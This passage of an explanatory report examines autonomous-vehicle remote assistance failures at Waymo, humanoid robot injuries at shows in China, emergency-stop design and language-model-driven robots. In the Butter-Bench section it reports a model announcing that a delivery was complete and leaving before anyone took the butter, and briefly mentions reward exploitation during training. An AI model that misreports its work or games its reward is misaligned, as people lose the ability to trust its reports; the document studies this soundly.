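Markey cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make it dangerous to drive a car remotely. This is most relevant to Tesla, whose remote staff can drive its robotaxis at up to 10 mph. Markey acknowledges that nobody has established a comparable limit for remote advice. When an agent takes several seconds to answer, an extra tenth of a second of signal delay makes little difference. For companies whose remote staff only give advice, a standard for total response time would be more useful than one for signal delay.

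The companies all said their vehicles would not act on bad advice. Interiano (2026) writes in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's driverless trucks act on a suggestion only when they can find a safe way to do so. If no one replies, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Zoox wrote that its robotaxis would not act on guidance that conflicts with reality. Markey doubted these assurances because of an incident in Texas three weeks before he sent his letters.

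### The school bus in Austin

Texas drivers must stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals, because children may be crossing the road. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars in Austin began driving on too early after stopping for school buses.

The cause was a conflict between two sensible rules, much like the one that sent Asimov's Speedy round in circles. One rule required the car to stay still for a bus with flashing lights, and the other required it to keep out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that the rules had worked together until a new software release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The software then sometimes classified the waiting car as blocking the bus, and the car moved off to clear the way.

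Waymo first saw this on 22 September 2025. It sent corrected software to all its cars between 5 and 17 November, and formally recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. By then it knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the error, but no collisions.

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside approached a school bus in Austin that was picking up children. The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this preliminary sequence of events:

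1. The Waymo car, coming from the opposite direction, was the first vehicle to stop.
2. Three other vehicles passed the bus.
3. The Waymo car's software asked remote assistance, "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another vehicle passed the bus.
5. An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind followed.

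Nobody was hurt. The car at first did the right thing, unlike most of the traffic around it, but a person's answer then led it to break the law.

Markey asked whether the agent had an American licence and whether the agent had seen an outdated picture because of a slow connection. Neither seems a likely explanation. The agent worked in Michigan, so Waymo's policy on foreign licences for its staff in the Philippines probably did not apply. The usual delay to a US centre is 150 milliseconds, but the bus's signals stayed on long enough for several vehicles to pass it. The agent may have had a poor view or answered too quickly, but the NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

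Markey's doubt about the companies' assurances is better founded. Waymo's software can reject a suggested path if the car's sensors detect a cyclist about to enter it. But in Austin, the software requested a fact from the agent because it could not determine that fact with confidence. The agent's answer was wrong, and checking for obstacles would not have revealed the error.

One remedy would be to let an agent's answer make a car more cautious but not less. Suppose that, in doubtful cases, the software mistakes active signals for inactive ones 10% of the time and an agent does so 1% of the time. A car that follows the agent alone would pass one in 100 buses with active signals, while a car that moves only when both the software and the agent classify the signals as off would pass one in 1,000, provided their mistakes are independent. Cars would sometimes wait behind buses unnecessarily,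 but that seems acceptable when children may be crossing.

The problem continued after January. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the 2025 recall had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had corrected the software. Wrong answers from agents could have caused some of them, since an update that makes cars stop for buses does not prevent an agent from telling a stopped car to proceed. NHTSA has not yet established the causes.

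### The San Francisco power cut

In December 2025, a month before an agent's wrong answer in Austin, a power cut put out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but their software sometimes asked an agent to confirm the situation first. The agents received far more requests than they could answer promptly, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

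A small pool of agents can serve a large fleet as long as cars need help at different times. Suppose 70 agents each need 15 seconds per request. Together they can answer 280 requests a minute, which is enough when cars send 200. If a power cut raises demand to 400 a minute, the backlog grows by 120 every minute. After ten minutes, 1,200 requests are waiting and a new one takes more than four minutes to reach an agent.

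Hiring enough remote staff for the worst day of the year would leave most of them idle on other days. Zoox takes a cheaper precaution by monitoring how busy its remote staff are and putting fewer robotaxis on the road if necessary. A company could also let its cars handle dark traffic lights without contacting remote staff. This would remove the queue of requests, but also a check that the company presumably had a reason to introduce.

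A third possibility is for cars to find a place to pull over by themselves when they have waited a long time for Waymo's staff to become free. They can already do this if they lose contact with the staff. A car parked at the kerb is much less of a nuisance than one standing in a junction.

### Closed freeway lanes

Remote assistance is least useful when the software does not recognise a problem. This seems to have happened repeatedly in 2026, when Waymo's cars drove into freeway lanes closed for construction.

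| Date in 2026 | What the cars did | What Waymo or the state did next |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April | One car passed ramp closure signs and entered a construction zone in Phoenix. | |
| 19 April | Five cars did the same. | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it dealt with closures. |
| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. | Waymo restricted freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 cars and updated their software. It began to return to freeways on 25 June. |
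| 1 October to 6 November | Cars were involved in eight closed-lane incidents. | Waymo issued another update on 6 November. |
| 9 November | Three more cars entered lanes marked off with cones. | California barred Waymo from its freeways from 11 November. Waymo then paused freeway rides nationwide and recalled 4,488 cars. |

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributed the spring incidents to two faults. The software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone and sometimes gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. For example, a car might have moved away from a lorry into an empty lane without giving enough weight to the cones closing it off.

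Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the Bay Area cars, told The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out as we got closer to the merge". An attentive human driver might also have found the merging lanes confusing, but would probably have slowed down.

The June update made the cars better at recognising construction zones, gave these zones a higher priority, and made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of closures it knew about in advance and made remote staff better able to help a car that had entered a construction zone. Slowing down is probably the change that helps human oversight most. A car covers 145 metres in five seconds at 65 mph but only 56 metres at 25 mph, so remote staff have a better chance of helping before the car reaches the workers.

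These changes were not enough. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) adds that the last three came only days after an update meant to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes.

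California's DMV based its order on two events. In the first, three cars entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) dates this to 5 November. It is unclear whether these are the three cars in the recall report, which gives the date as 9 November. In the second event, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes a video in which an officer cut across the car's path to make it brake.

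According to KQED's *Hazard to Public Safety* (2026), the DMV called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars repeatedly entered places where people were working. Waymo described the episodes as "largely isolated incidents". That description is hard to defend after two updates and at least 24 incidents, although the incidents were rare compared with the distance the cars had driven.

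Before Waymo can resume driverless freeway driving, the DMV wants evidence that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. City rides have continued, and Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. It has therefore gone back to continuous human monitoring for the kind of driving its software handled badly.

### How much watching would it take?

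Waymo could in principle have prevented the autumn incidents by having somebody watch every car. The recall figures allow a rough estimate of the monitoring required.

The eleven incidents took place over 40 days. At four million miles a week, the fleet would have driven about 23 million miles in that time, or 2.1 million miles per incident. At an average of 25 mph, that is about 83,000 hours of monitoring per incident. A monitor who works 2,000 hours a year would need more than 40 years to see one.

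This estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. It uses February's figure of four million miles a week, but Waymo had about 50% more cars by November. If mileage grew as fast as the fleet, the incidents were rarer than estimated. However, cars can enter closed freeway lanes only while driving on freeways, so the rate per freeway mile must be higher. Waymo's mileage figure does not separate freeways from other roads, but the last row of the table shows the rate if freeways made up a tenth of the total.

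| Assumption | Miles per incident | Hours of watching per incident |
|---|---|---|
| All driving, at February's mileage | 2.1 million | 83,000 |
| All driving, with mileage growing in line with the fleet | 3.1 million | 124,000 |
| Freeways only, at a tenth of February's mileage and 60 mph | 210,000 | 3,500 |

Even 3,500 hours is nearly two years of full-time work. The research on vigilance suggests that few people would still be alert when the car reached a closure, and they would have only a few seconds to recognise it and respond. The count includes only incidents that Waymo identified, and a monitor would also have to watch for other errors, so something would need attention more often than these figures indicate.

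Tracking road closures would take far less effort than watching every car. The Phoenix construction zones were planned in advance, so staff could have checked the schedule each day and kept the fleet away from those ramps. Staff could also respond to the first mistake at each site. If the seven cars in the Bay Area reached the same closure one after another, an alert after the first could have diverted some or all of the other six. Staff looking for patterns across the fleet would have minutes or hours to make a decision that a person watching a single car would have to make in seconds.

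It would not work for every closure, because road crews sometimes have to close a lane without notice after a crash. The first car to arrive would still depend on its own software.

### Waymo's crash statistics

Despite these failures, Waymo reports a very good crash record. In its February letter to Markey, the company said its cars had 90% fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers in the same areas, over their first 127 million driverless miles. By November, according to Potter, it claimed 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries. Its cars were driving more than four million miles a week, so by then they would have driven over 270 million miles in total.

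The comparison is simple in principle:

*reduction = 1 − (Waymo's crashes per mile / human drivers' crashes per mile)*

If human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over a certain distance and Waymo's cars had 180, the reduction is 82%. Choosing the right human drivers for the comparison is difficult because city streets and rural highways have different crash rates, so Waymo compares its cars with people who drive in the same areas.

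Waymo has an interest in the result, but outsiders can check part of it. Companies must report crashes to NHTSA, and Waymo does not ask the agency to keep its crash descriptions confidential. The figure for human drivers is harder to verify. People do not report every minor crash to the police, so analysts must estimate how many are missing, and a higher estimate makes Waymo look better. Serious crashes are more likely to be reported, so this uncertainty affects them less.

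Another objection is that ordinary traffic includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, often in old cars. A sober, attentive person in a new car with automatic emergency braking would be a harder standard to meet. A city that wants to know whether robotaxis reduce injuries should compare them with the drivers they replace, but a passenger choosing between Waymo and a careful friend might prefer the harder standard.

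The record is also much weaker evidence about deaths than about injuries. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, over a little more than three trillion miles of driving. At that rate, 270 million miles would involve three or four deaths, so one or two more or fewer fatal crashes would change the result a great deal.

None of these objections seems strong enough to explain an 82% difference. Waymo's cars are probably much less likely than human drivers to injure someone, at least on the kinds of road where they have driven most of their miles. But the statistic counts only crashes, so it excludes the 24 freeway intrusions and the illegal pass in Austin, in which nobody was hit. It can therefore miss dangerous driving that has not yet caused a crash.

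### One error in thousands of cars

A fleet can be safer than human drivers on average and still be worse at one task. Using the same invented figures, suppose a fault at roadworks adds 20 injury crashes to the fleet's 180. The total of 200 is still 80% below the 1,000 that human drivers would have had. But if only five of those 1,000 would have happened at roadworks, the people working there now face at least four times the danger. Passengers and other road users get most of the benefit, while a small group of workers bears the added risk.

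Errors also repeat because the cars share their software. If each of seven human drivers independently had a 1% chance of misreading a confusing set of cones, all seven would do so about once in 100 trillion times. When one Waymo car misreads them, the next one probably will too, since it has the same software and sees much the same scene. (Human drivers are not entirely independent either. In Austin, five of them passed the same school bus.)

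Waymo also recalled its cars in May 2026 because they might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a fast road, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Another recall in November concerned junctions where police direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that it followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Both recalls involve unfamiliar conditions that a human driver might also meet only a few times a year.

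Shared software also lets a company correct every car at once, which is a large advantage. Waymo updated its whole driverless fleet in two weeks in June, and nobody can retrain thousands of human drivers that quickly. But an update can also introduce an error across the fleet, as the August 2025 release did with school buses. The 270 million miles were driven on many versions of the software, so most of them are not evidence about how a new release behaves.

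Regulators would therefore learn more from separate figures for each software release and each type of hazard than from a single average. For school buses, the useful figures are how many stopped buses the cars met and how many they passed illegally. Waymo evidently considers the comparison with human drivers relevant, because it looked at how often they pass school buses before it decided on the 2025 recall. Publishing such figures would show within weeks whether an update had worked, without waiting for injuries.

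## Humanoid robots among crowds, 2025 and 2026

A robot that makes far fewer decisions of its own than a Waymo car can still hurt someone. On 1 June 2026, a humanoid robot kicked a young boy in the stomach during a martial arts show in Urumqi, in China's Xinjiang region. The robot was probably performing a stored routine.

East Idaho News' *You have to see this! Child kicked by robot at amusement park* describes footage of a robot throwing a few punches, turning in a circle and kicking a boy while children and adults stood around it. The boy doubled over in pain but had no serious injuries. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* identifies the robot as "likely" a G1, made by the Chinese company Unitree, and notes that nobody has established the exact cause of the kick.

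### What is known about the Xinjiang kick

People usually program the moves for such shows in advance, according to Lim's *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* (2026). TechRadar's *I just watched a robot kick a child and I'm over it* adds that robots like this one typically combine stored moves with remote control. *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026), from the Russian state outlet RT en Español, reports that the boy's parents said staff were operating the robot and that it was not autonomous. These accounts are compatible, since a member of staff may have steered the robot and selected the kick while software moved its legs. The kick could also have been the next step in a longer sequence that nobody interrupted.

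It is unclear whether the robot could have detected the boy. Unitree equips the G1 with a depth camera and lidar, but a stored routine does not have to use them. The software can keep the robot upright during a kick by tracking its joint angles and body tilt and adjusting the motors many times a second, without any information about the audience. If the Xinjiang routine worked this way, the software would have had no sign of the boy until the impact.

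The crowd was too close. *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026), an article in China Newsweek (中国新闻周刊), reports that there were no solid barriers and that many children were watching at close range. Nobody seems to have measured the distance, but a G1's legs are about 0.6 metres long, so the boy was probably within a metre of the robot. Lim writes that he leaned in, while Futurism says he did nothing wrong. TechRadar describes the robot dancing down an aisle of children, so it may have moved towards him.

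Staff were present, but it is not known how many there were, what training they had, or whether anyone was holding a stop button. *Robot Kicks Small Child In Stomach During Event* (Zwiezen, 2026) reports that the boy's mother complained that staff were "slow to react". A quicker response would have helped the boy afterwards but could hardly have prevented the kick, because a spinning kick takes about a second or less. Staff had a better chance of preventing the injury before the kick started, by moving the children back.

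In its subheading, *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) attributes to engineers the claim that the robot worked "as intended". The article names no engineers and gives no source, so this is weak evidence. The claim could still be true, since a robot that accurately reproduces a stored kick is working as built. That would rule out a broken part, but the show could still have been badly planned.

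### The kick in Xiangyang

A similar accident seven months earlier has a clearer explanation. On 12 November 2025, a five-year-old girl visited a science museum in Xiangyang, in central China, with her nursery. 紫牛新闻's *5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落* (2026), an article from the Yangtse Evening Post, gives her mother's account of the security footage, in which staff steered the robot towards the children and it took two steps forward and spun with one leg raised. It kicked the girl, who had been standing still, in the face. She needed three stitches in her face and eventually lost four milk teeth.

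The museum said the operator had misjudged the safe distance and operated the robot wrongly. *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿，涉事方回应：已与家属达成和解* (Yangcheng Evening News, 2026) reports that the robot was a Unitree model in a test rehearsal for a show that had not yet opened to the public. That account does not explain why nursery children were standing around the robot. The family asked for the robot's logs, the operator's training records and an investigation report, but had received none of them by late August 2026. The museum's operating company settled with the family that month.

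If the museum is right, the operator approved the kick and caused the accident by misjudging the distance. Requiring a person's approval is a weak safeguard when that person makes the mistake. A barrier, a second member of staff or software that blocks kicks when someone is within range could have prevented the accident.

The routine may have worked perfectly in an empty room. Engineers could run it there a thousand times and confirm that the robot kicks accurately and keeps its balance, without learning what happens when a child is in the way. A robot that cannot change a routine designed for a clear floor will perform it the same way in a crowd.

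The OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026), an AI-generated summary, describes a robot in a shopping mall that hit a child in the face with its arm and kept dancing. In Chengdu in February 2026, a robot about 1.6 metres tall left its planned path for unknown reasons and knocked over an elderly spectator, who was bruised.

Such shows are becoming much more common because robots are getting cheaper. The magazine 中国新闻周刊 cites a forecast that China's robot rental market would grow from about 1 billion yuan in 2025 to more than 10 billion in 2026. An amusement park manager, under the pseudonym Huang Nan, told the magazine that anyone who can afford a robot can start a business with it. Huang's park bans large, fast movements near children, clears the crowd before big moves and assigns an operator and a safety officer to each show. These precautions are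 voluntary because the industry has no common standard.

### Thrashing robots and the Beijing crash

Videos from 2025 of the Unitree H1, a larger humanoid, spread widely because the robot seemed to attack people. There is little evidence about what caused these incidents. OECD's *Malfunctioning Humanoid Robot Attacks Festival Attendee* (2025) attributes one at a festival in Tianjin to "a programming or sensor error", a description too broad to identify the fault.

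For a second incident, during testing, OECD's *Unitree H1 Malfunction* (2025) gives a more specific cause: badly tuned software that was trying to rebalance the robot. This is also an AI-generated summary, and Unitree does not appear to have confirmed it, but the explanation is plausible. Suppose the software measures how far the robot is leaning and orders a correction equal to *k* times the lean:

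*new lean = (1 − k) × old lean*

If *k* is 0.5, a lean of 4 degrees shrinks to 2 and then 1. If *k* is 2.5, the lean changes direction with each correction and grows to 6, 9 and then 13.5 degrees, so the robot thrashes with growing force. (DART's corrections were too weak.) The H1 stopped only when someone cut the power.

In August 2026, a humanoid sprinted past the finish line during practice for the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing and hit a padded wall at high speed. It stumbled backwards and fell, and sparks flew from its hip. Landymore (2026), in *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We've Ever Seen*, could not independently confirm the video, although several people had apparently filmed the crash from different angles.

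Nobody has published a technical cause. The software may have failed to detect the finish line, or the robot may have been unable to slow down in time. A robot running at 10 metres per second that slows by 2.5 metres per second each second needs 20 metres to stop, even if its software or operator reacts instantly. This robot hit a padded wall rather than a crowd, and OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions and Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events* (2026) mentions property damage in this and other failures around the games, but no injuries.

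### How factories keep people away

Factories have used powerful robots for decades without relying on someone to watch each one. A conventional robot arm usually stands inside a fence, and opening the gate stops it. Where workers need frequent access, engineers may install a light curtain, a row of light beams that stops the arm when someone interrupts a beam. If a technician has to be near a moving arm to program it, safety standards limit the arm's speed to 250 millimetres per second, and the technician holds a switch that stops the arm when released.

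Engineers calculate how far a light curtain should be from the danger:

*minimum distance = walking speed × time to stop + allowance for reaching*

Safety calculations commonly assume a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second. If the arm stops 0.4 seconds after someone breaks a beam of the light curtain, that person can walk 0.64 metres before it stops, so the curtain must be at least 0.64 metres plus an allowance from the arm.

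A similar calculation works for a robot show, except that the robot may also be moving towards the audience. Suppose a child approaches at 1.6 metres per second, the robot advances at 1 metre per second and its leg reaches 0.6 metres. An operator takes 1.5 seconds to notice the danger and stop the robot, while an automatic scanner takes 0.5.

| Arrangement | Minimum distance between robot and audience |
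|---|---|
| Operator with a stop button, no barrier | 4.5 metres |
| Automatic scanner, no barrier | 1.9 metres |
| Operator with a stop button, solid barrier | 2.1 metres |

These figures are invented, but they show that a barrier can more than halve the space an operator needs, because it stops people from moving towards the robot. They also suggest that an operator with a stop button could not have protected children standing within a metre of the robot in Xinjiang.

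Keeping people away from a robot is less practical when the robot is meant for contact with them. A fence would stop a humanoid from helping a patient out of bed, and venues often advertise the chance to get close to the robots. The Xiangyang museum had earlier published a video inviting visitors to dance with one. In such cases, it is better to limit the robot's speed and force whenever people are within reach, and to allow kicks only when the surrounding area is empty.

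### Injuries inside the fence

Factory safeguards work best when people stay outside them. In *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023) identified 41 deaths, or fewer than two a year. In most cases, a robot fixed in place struck a worker while moving under its own power, often during maintenance. Layne found the cases through a keyword search of official records, so the true number may be higher.

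*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) identified 77 robot accidents in severe injury reports submitted to US regulators between 2015 and 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of them, and the most common resulting injuries included amputated fingers and fractures of the head and torso.

Maintenance is dangerous because the worker has to go inside the fence. An arm that looks switched off may be waiting for its next instruction. The usual precaution is to cut the power and padlock the switch so nobody can restart the robot while someone is inside. The repairman killed in Akashi had not shut the arm down as instructed.

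These figures suggest that accidents are a risk at shows without barriers. Like maintenance workers inside a factory robot's fence, spectators there have nothing separating them from the robot, but they are untrained and the robot is switched on. The figures do not show whether humanoids are more or less dangerous than factory arms, because nobody has comparable records of injuries and operating hours for both.

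### The emergency stop problem

Standards for machinery allow two kinds of emergency stop. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately, while a category 1 stop brings the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts the power. Either usually works for a fixed arm, because brakes hold its joints in place. A humanoid stays upright only while its motors keep making small corrections, so a category 0 stop can make it fall.

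The fall can itself injure someone. A G1 weighs about 32 kilograms and is about 1.3 metres tall. If it toppled like a rigid post, the top of its head would reach the ground at:

*speed = √(3 × 9.8 × 1.3) ≈ 6.2 metres per second*

That is about 14 mph. A limp robot would probably fold at the knees and hit the ground more slowly, but a small child beside it would still be in danger. The robot might land up to about 1.3 metres away in any direction, more than twice the reach of its leg. Allowing for a fall would add 0.7 metres to each distance in the table.

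A category 1 stop seems better suited to a humanoid, which could kneel or sit down before losing power. But kneeling or sitting relies on the balancing software, and a fault in that software may be why someone pressed the button. If the H1's rebalancing was at fault, a command to kneel might only have prolonged the thrashing. DART's collision avoidance system had a similar weakness.

One compromise is to briefly attempt a controlled stop, then cut the power if independent sensors show that the stop is failing. The motors can also act as brakes, so that the robot sinks to the ground instead of dropping. But no method can guarantee a gentle landing from every position. A robot in the middle of a spinning kick has only one foot on the ground and may have no way to kneel safely. The safest response also depends on what is happening around the robot, as it did for the Cruise car that pulled over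 after a collision.

Robots also fall when nobody has pressed an emergency stop. Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026) reports that Unitree's new H2-X lost part of a leg after a failed side flip at a demonstration in Hangzhou in October 2026. Audiences therefore need to be out of reach of a falling robot and any pieces that break off, whatever kind of emergency stop it has.

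### The draft safety standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is developing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", such as humanoids that must keep balancing to stay upright. Its central problem is how to make such a robot safe when it loses its balance or somebody needs to stop it. Engineers involved have discussed moving the robot into a stable posture before cutting power, instead of assuming that an immediate power cut is safe.

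The standard was still an early draft in 2025. ISO commonly takes about three years to develop a standard, and the requirements can change considerably before publication. Manufacturers can use the draft as guidance but cannot claim to meet the standard until it is published. Unlike the EU's Machinery Regulation, ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

Research on the underlying engineering is further ahead. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies published between 2021 and 2025. Most were about physical safety, including sensors for avoiding collisions, flexible parts that soften impacts, and control software that handles falls and broken components. Sárosi found that work on standards was less common and lagged behind the technology. These measures address several parts of the emergency stop problem, but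 a venue that hires a robot still needs to know which combination is good enough.

Even once finished, ISO 25785-1 would not cover the Xinjiang show, because the standard is for industrial robots. Experts quoted by 中国新闻周刊 want safety assessments and accident reports for robots in places such as malls and schools, along with common training standards for operators. Huang asked how far away children should stand and whether the person holding the remote control needs a licence.

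## Robots run by language models

The humanoids that kicked children in Xinjiang and Xiangyang were probably replaying stored moves. A language model lets a robot attempt tasks without stored moves. Someone can ask for a snack in ordinary words, and the software works out where to go, what to pick up and when the job is finished. This makes robots more useful but their behaviour much harder to predict.

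### From an instruction to a movement

Many of these robots divide the work between two models. The planner is a language model that accepts images as well as text and breaks a task into steps. A second model, called a vision-language-action model (VLA), turns each step into motor commands. (π0, which learned to choose its task by the camera position, is a VLA.) Google DeepMind's robots work this way, as Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, explains. If someone asks for a watering can to go in a green bin, the process is roughly as follows:

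1. The planner receives the instruction and video from the robot's cameras.
2. It writes a list of steps, such as walking to the table and picking up the can.
3. It sends the first step to the VLA, which moves the joints.
4. It checks the video to see whether the step worked, then repeats it or sends the next one.

Errors can occur at every stage. The planner may misread the scene, lack a basic fact about the physical world, or take the instruction too literally. The VLA may carry out a well-chosen step badly, and the planner may fail to detect the error.

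Google's own tests give some idea of how much each stage contributes to failures. *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026) lists the figures from the company's charts. The planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, scored 60.0% when it directed a VLA on a real robot and 74.0% when it directed a person operating a robot by remote control. Better motor control would therefore prevent some failures, but the score was still 26 points short of 100% with a person at the controls. The VLA's success rate also varied widely between similar tasks. It succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in.

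Checking progress is another weak point. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that the planner placed video frames in the correct fifth of a task 57.4% of the time. That was better than competing models, but a robot that misjudges its progress might let go of a bulb too soon. (During training, a similar mistake by a scoring model can lead to reward exploitation.)

### Butter-Bench

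*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested language models as planners, separately from motor control. The researchers work at Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models on practical jobs. Their robot had wheels, a camera, lidar and a tray. It could already map an office and steer around obstacles, so it needed no vision-language-action model (VLA). The language model chose one action at a time, such as driving forward, taking a photograph or sending a message.

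The overall job was to deliver butter. Six models attempted each task five times, and three people steered the same robot remotely without knowing the layout of the office.

| Task | Average of six models | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find packages near the exit | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| Work out which package contains butter | 43% | 80% | 100% |
| Notice that the user has left their desk | 0% | 0% | 100% |
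| Wait until the user confirms taking the butter | 10% | 20% | 67% |
| Plan a long route in short stages | 20% | 60% | 100% |
| Complete the whole delivery | 27% | 40% | 100% |

The best model overall, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 40%, compared with 95% for people. These scores are from October 2025, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. Each task was attempted only five times, so one lucky run adds 20 points to that task's score. Sharrock and colleagues thought the 60% score for route planning was mostly luck, because the robot had drifted around a corner after repeated failures.

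Many of the failures occurred because the models took requests too literally. A user who says "bring it to me" wants the butter brought to where they are, but no model recognised that the user had moved from the place marked on the map. In another trial, Grok 4 announced that the butter had arrived and sent the robot back to its charger six seconds later, before anyone could have taken the butter.

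The models also lacked physical common sense. One tried to drive the robot down a flight of stairs until the researchers told it that the robot had wheels. Nobody could list every such fact for a more complex robot.

The best-known episode happened during early development, when the robot ran on an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.5. The robot's battery was running down and its charging dock had malfunctioned. After repeatedly failing to dock, the model produced pages of increasingly theatrical text, including a mock therapy session, a musical and a line from HAL 9000. Sharrock and colleagues could not reproduce this with newer models. Claude Sonnet 4 only used more capital letters and emojis.

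The circumstances suggest that the text resulted from repeated prompting rather than panic. The control program kept sending the same instruction to dock, so the model had to keep responding to a task it could not complete. Its first two replies had sensibly suggested that a person check the dock or move the robot closer. Someone reading those replies could have solved the problem before the model wrote the musical.

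### Project Fetch

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) tested how much a language model could help people program a robot. In August 2025, eight Anthropic researchers with little robotics experience were randomly split into two teams that tried to make a robot dog fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude. That team completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other completed six. On the tasks both finished, the team with Claude took about half as long. Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball autonomously.

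The team with Claude also caused the day's most alarming moment when it told its robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than five metres away. The organiser grabbed the robot and switched it off before it hit anything. The robot had followed its instruction exactly, but the people on the team had miscalculated how far it would walk.

The same team trained its software to recognise green balls, which worked until someone put the ball on green artificial grass. Anthropic points out that people chose this unhelpful description of the target, and that an AI model could easily make the same choice.

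By June 2026, a newer model could do most of the programming alone. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) repeated the computer-based tasks with Claude Opus 4.7. The model took under 10 minutes to finish the four tasks that both teams had completed, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 for the team without. In 2025, the best Claude model could not even connect to the robot without help.

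Opus 4.7 still could not get the robot to fetch the ball. It moved the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the starting point, but could not correct the robot's movements precisely enough as the ball rolled. A researcher with more robotics experience managed to program the robot to do this, and Ilie and colleagues think current models probably could too, with more time and supporting software.

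Progress has also been fast on household tasks. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* reports that Physical Intelligence completed 11 of 15 challenges within months, although their designer had expected them to take years.

A mid-2026 test with a small drone shows that reliability is improving more slowly than peak performance. In Anthropic's *Project Pilot*, Andon Labs asked 15 models to write software for finding and following a person in an office. The best of them, Claude Fable 5, matched a reference solution made by people and AI together on four of the five subtasks in its best runs, but averaged only three. It had trouble building a 3D model of the office from video. In a real flight, an error in the 3D model carried over into navigation, and the drone flew at a wall that the software had mistaken for a doorway.

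### Recognising danger

In the science-fiction test described earlier, a model judged written options. Some of the same researchers later helped build ASIMOV-2.0, a test closer to a robot's work. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes this test, which has 319 written scenes based on American hospital reports, 287 computer-generated videos of scenes becoming dangerous, and 164 images paired with a robot's physical limits, such as the maximum weight it can lift.

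In September 2025, three leading models correctly identified the most likely injury in an average of 92.3% of written scenes. Two of them, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, scored 27 and 40 percentage points lower on video. When asked to point to objects a robot could safely handle, the models tested chose at least one unsuitable object in 38.6% to 75% of images. The models apparently contained a lot of information about danger but often failed to apply it to images and video.

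Larger models generally did better than small, fast ones, and all the models did better when they reasoned more before answering. Larger models and longer reasoning both take more time, which a moving robot may not have.

Scores in 2026 are much higher. Google compared its planners with two general-purpose models on following safety instructions and on detecting people nearby:

| Model | Safety instructions | People within one metre |
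|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 (April 2026) | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 (July 2026) | 97.9% | 93.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |

Google had an interest in the result, but its figures show that specialising a model for robots does not necessarily make it safer. ER 1.6 did far worse than both general-purpose models.

A score of 93.0% is poor for a safety device, though impressive for a language model. If every error were a missed person, a robot that people approached 50 times a day would miss three or four of those approaches. Utomo also notes that the version of ER 2 for live video accepts only one image per second. Someone walking at 1.6 metres per second could go from outside the one-metre zone to touching the robot between two images.

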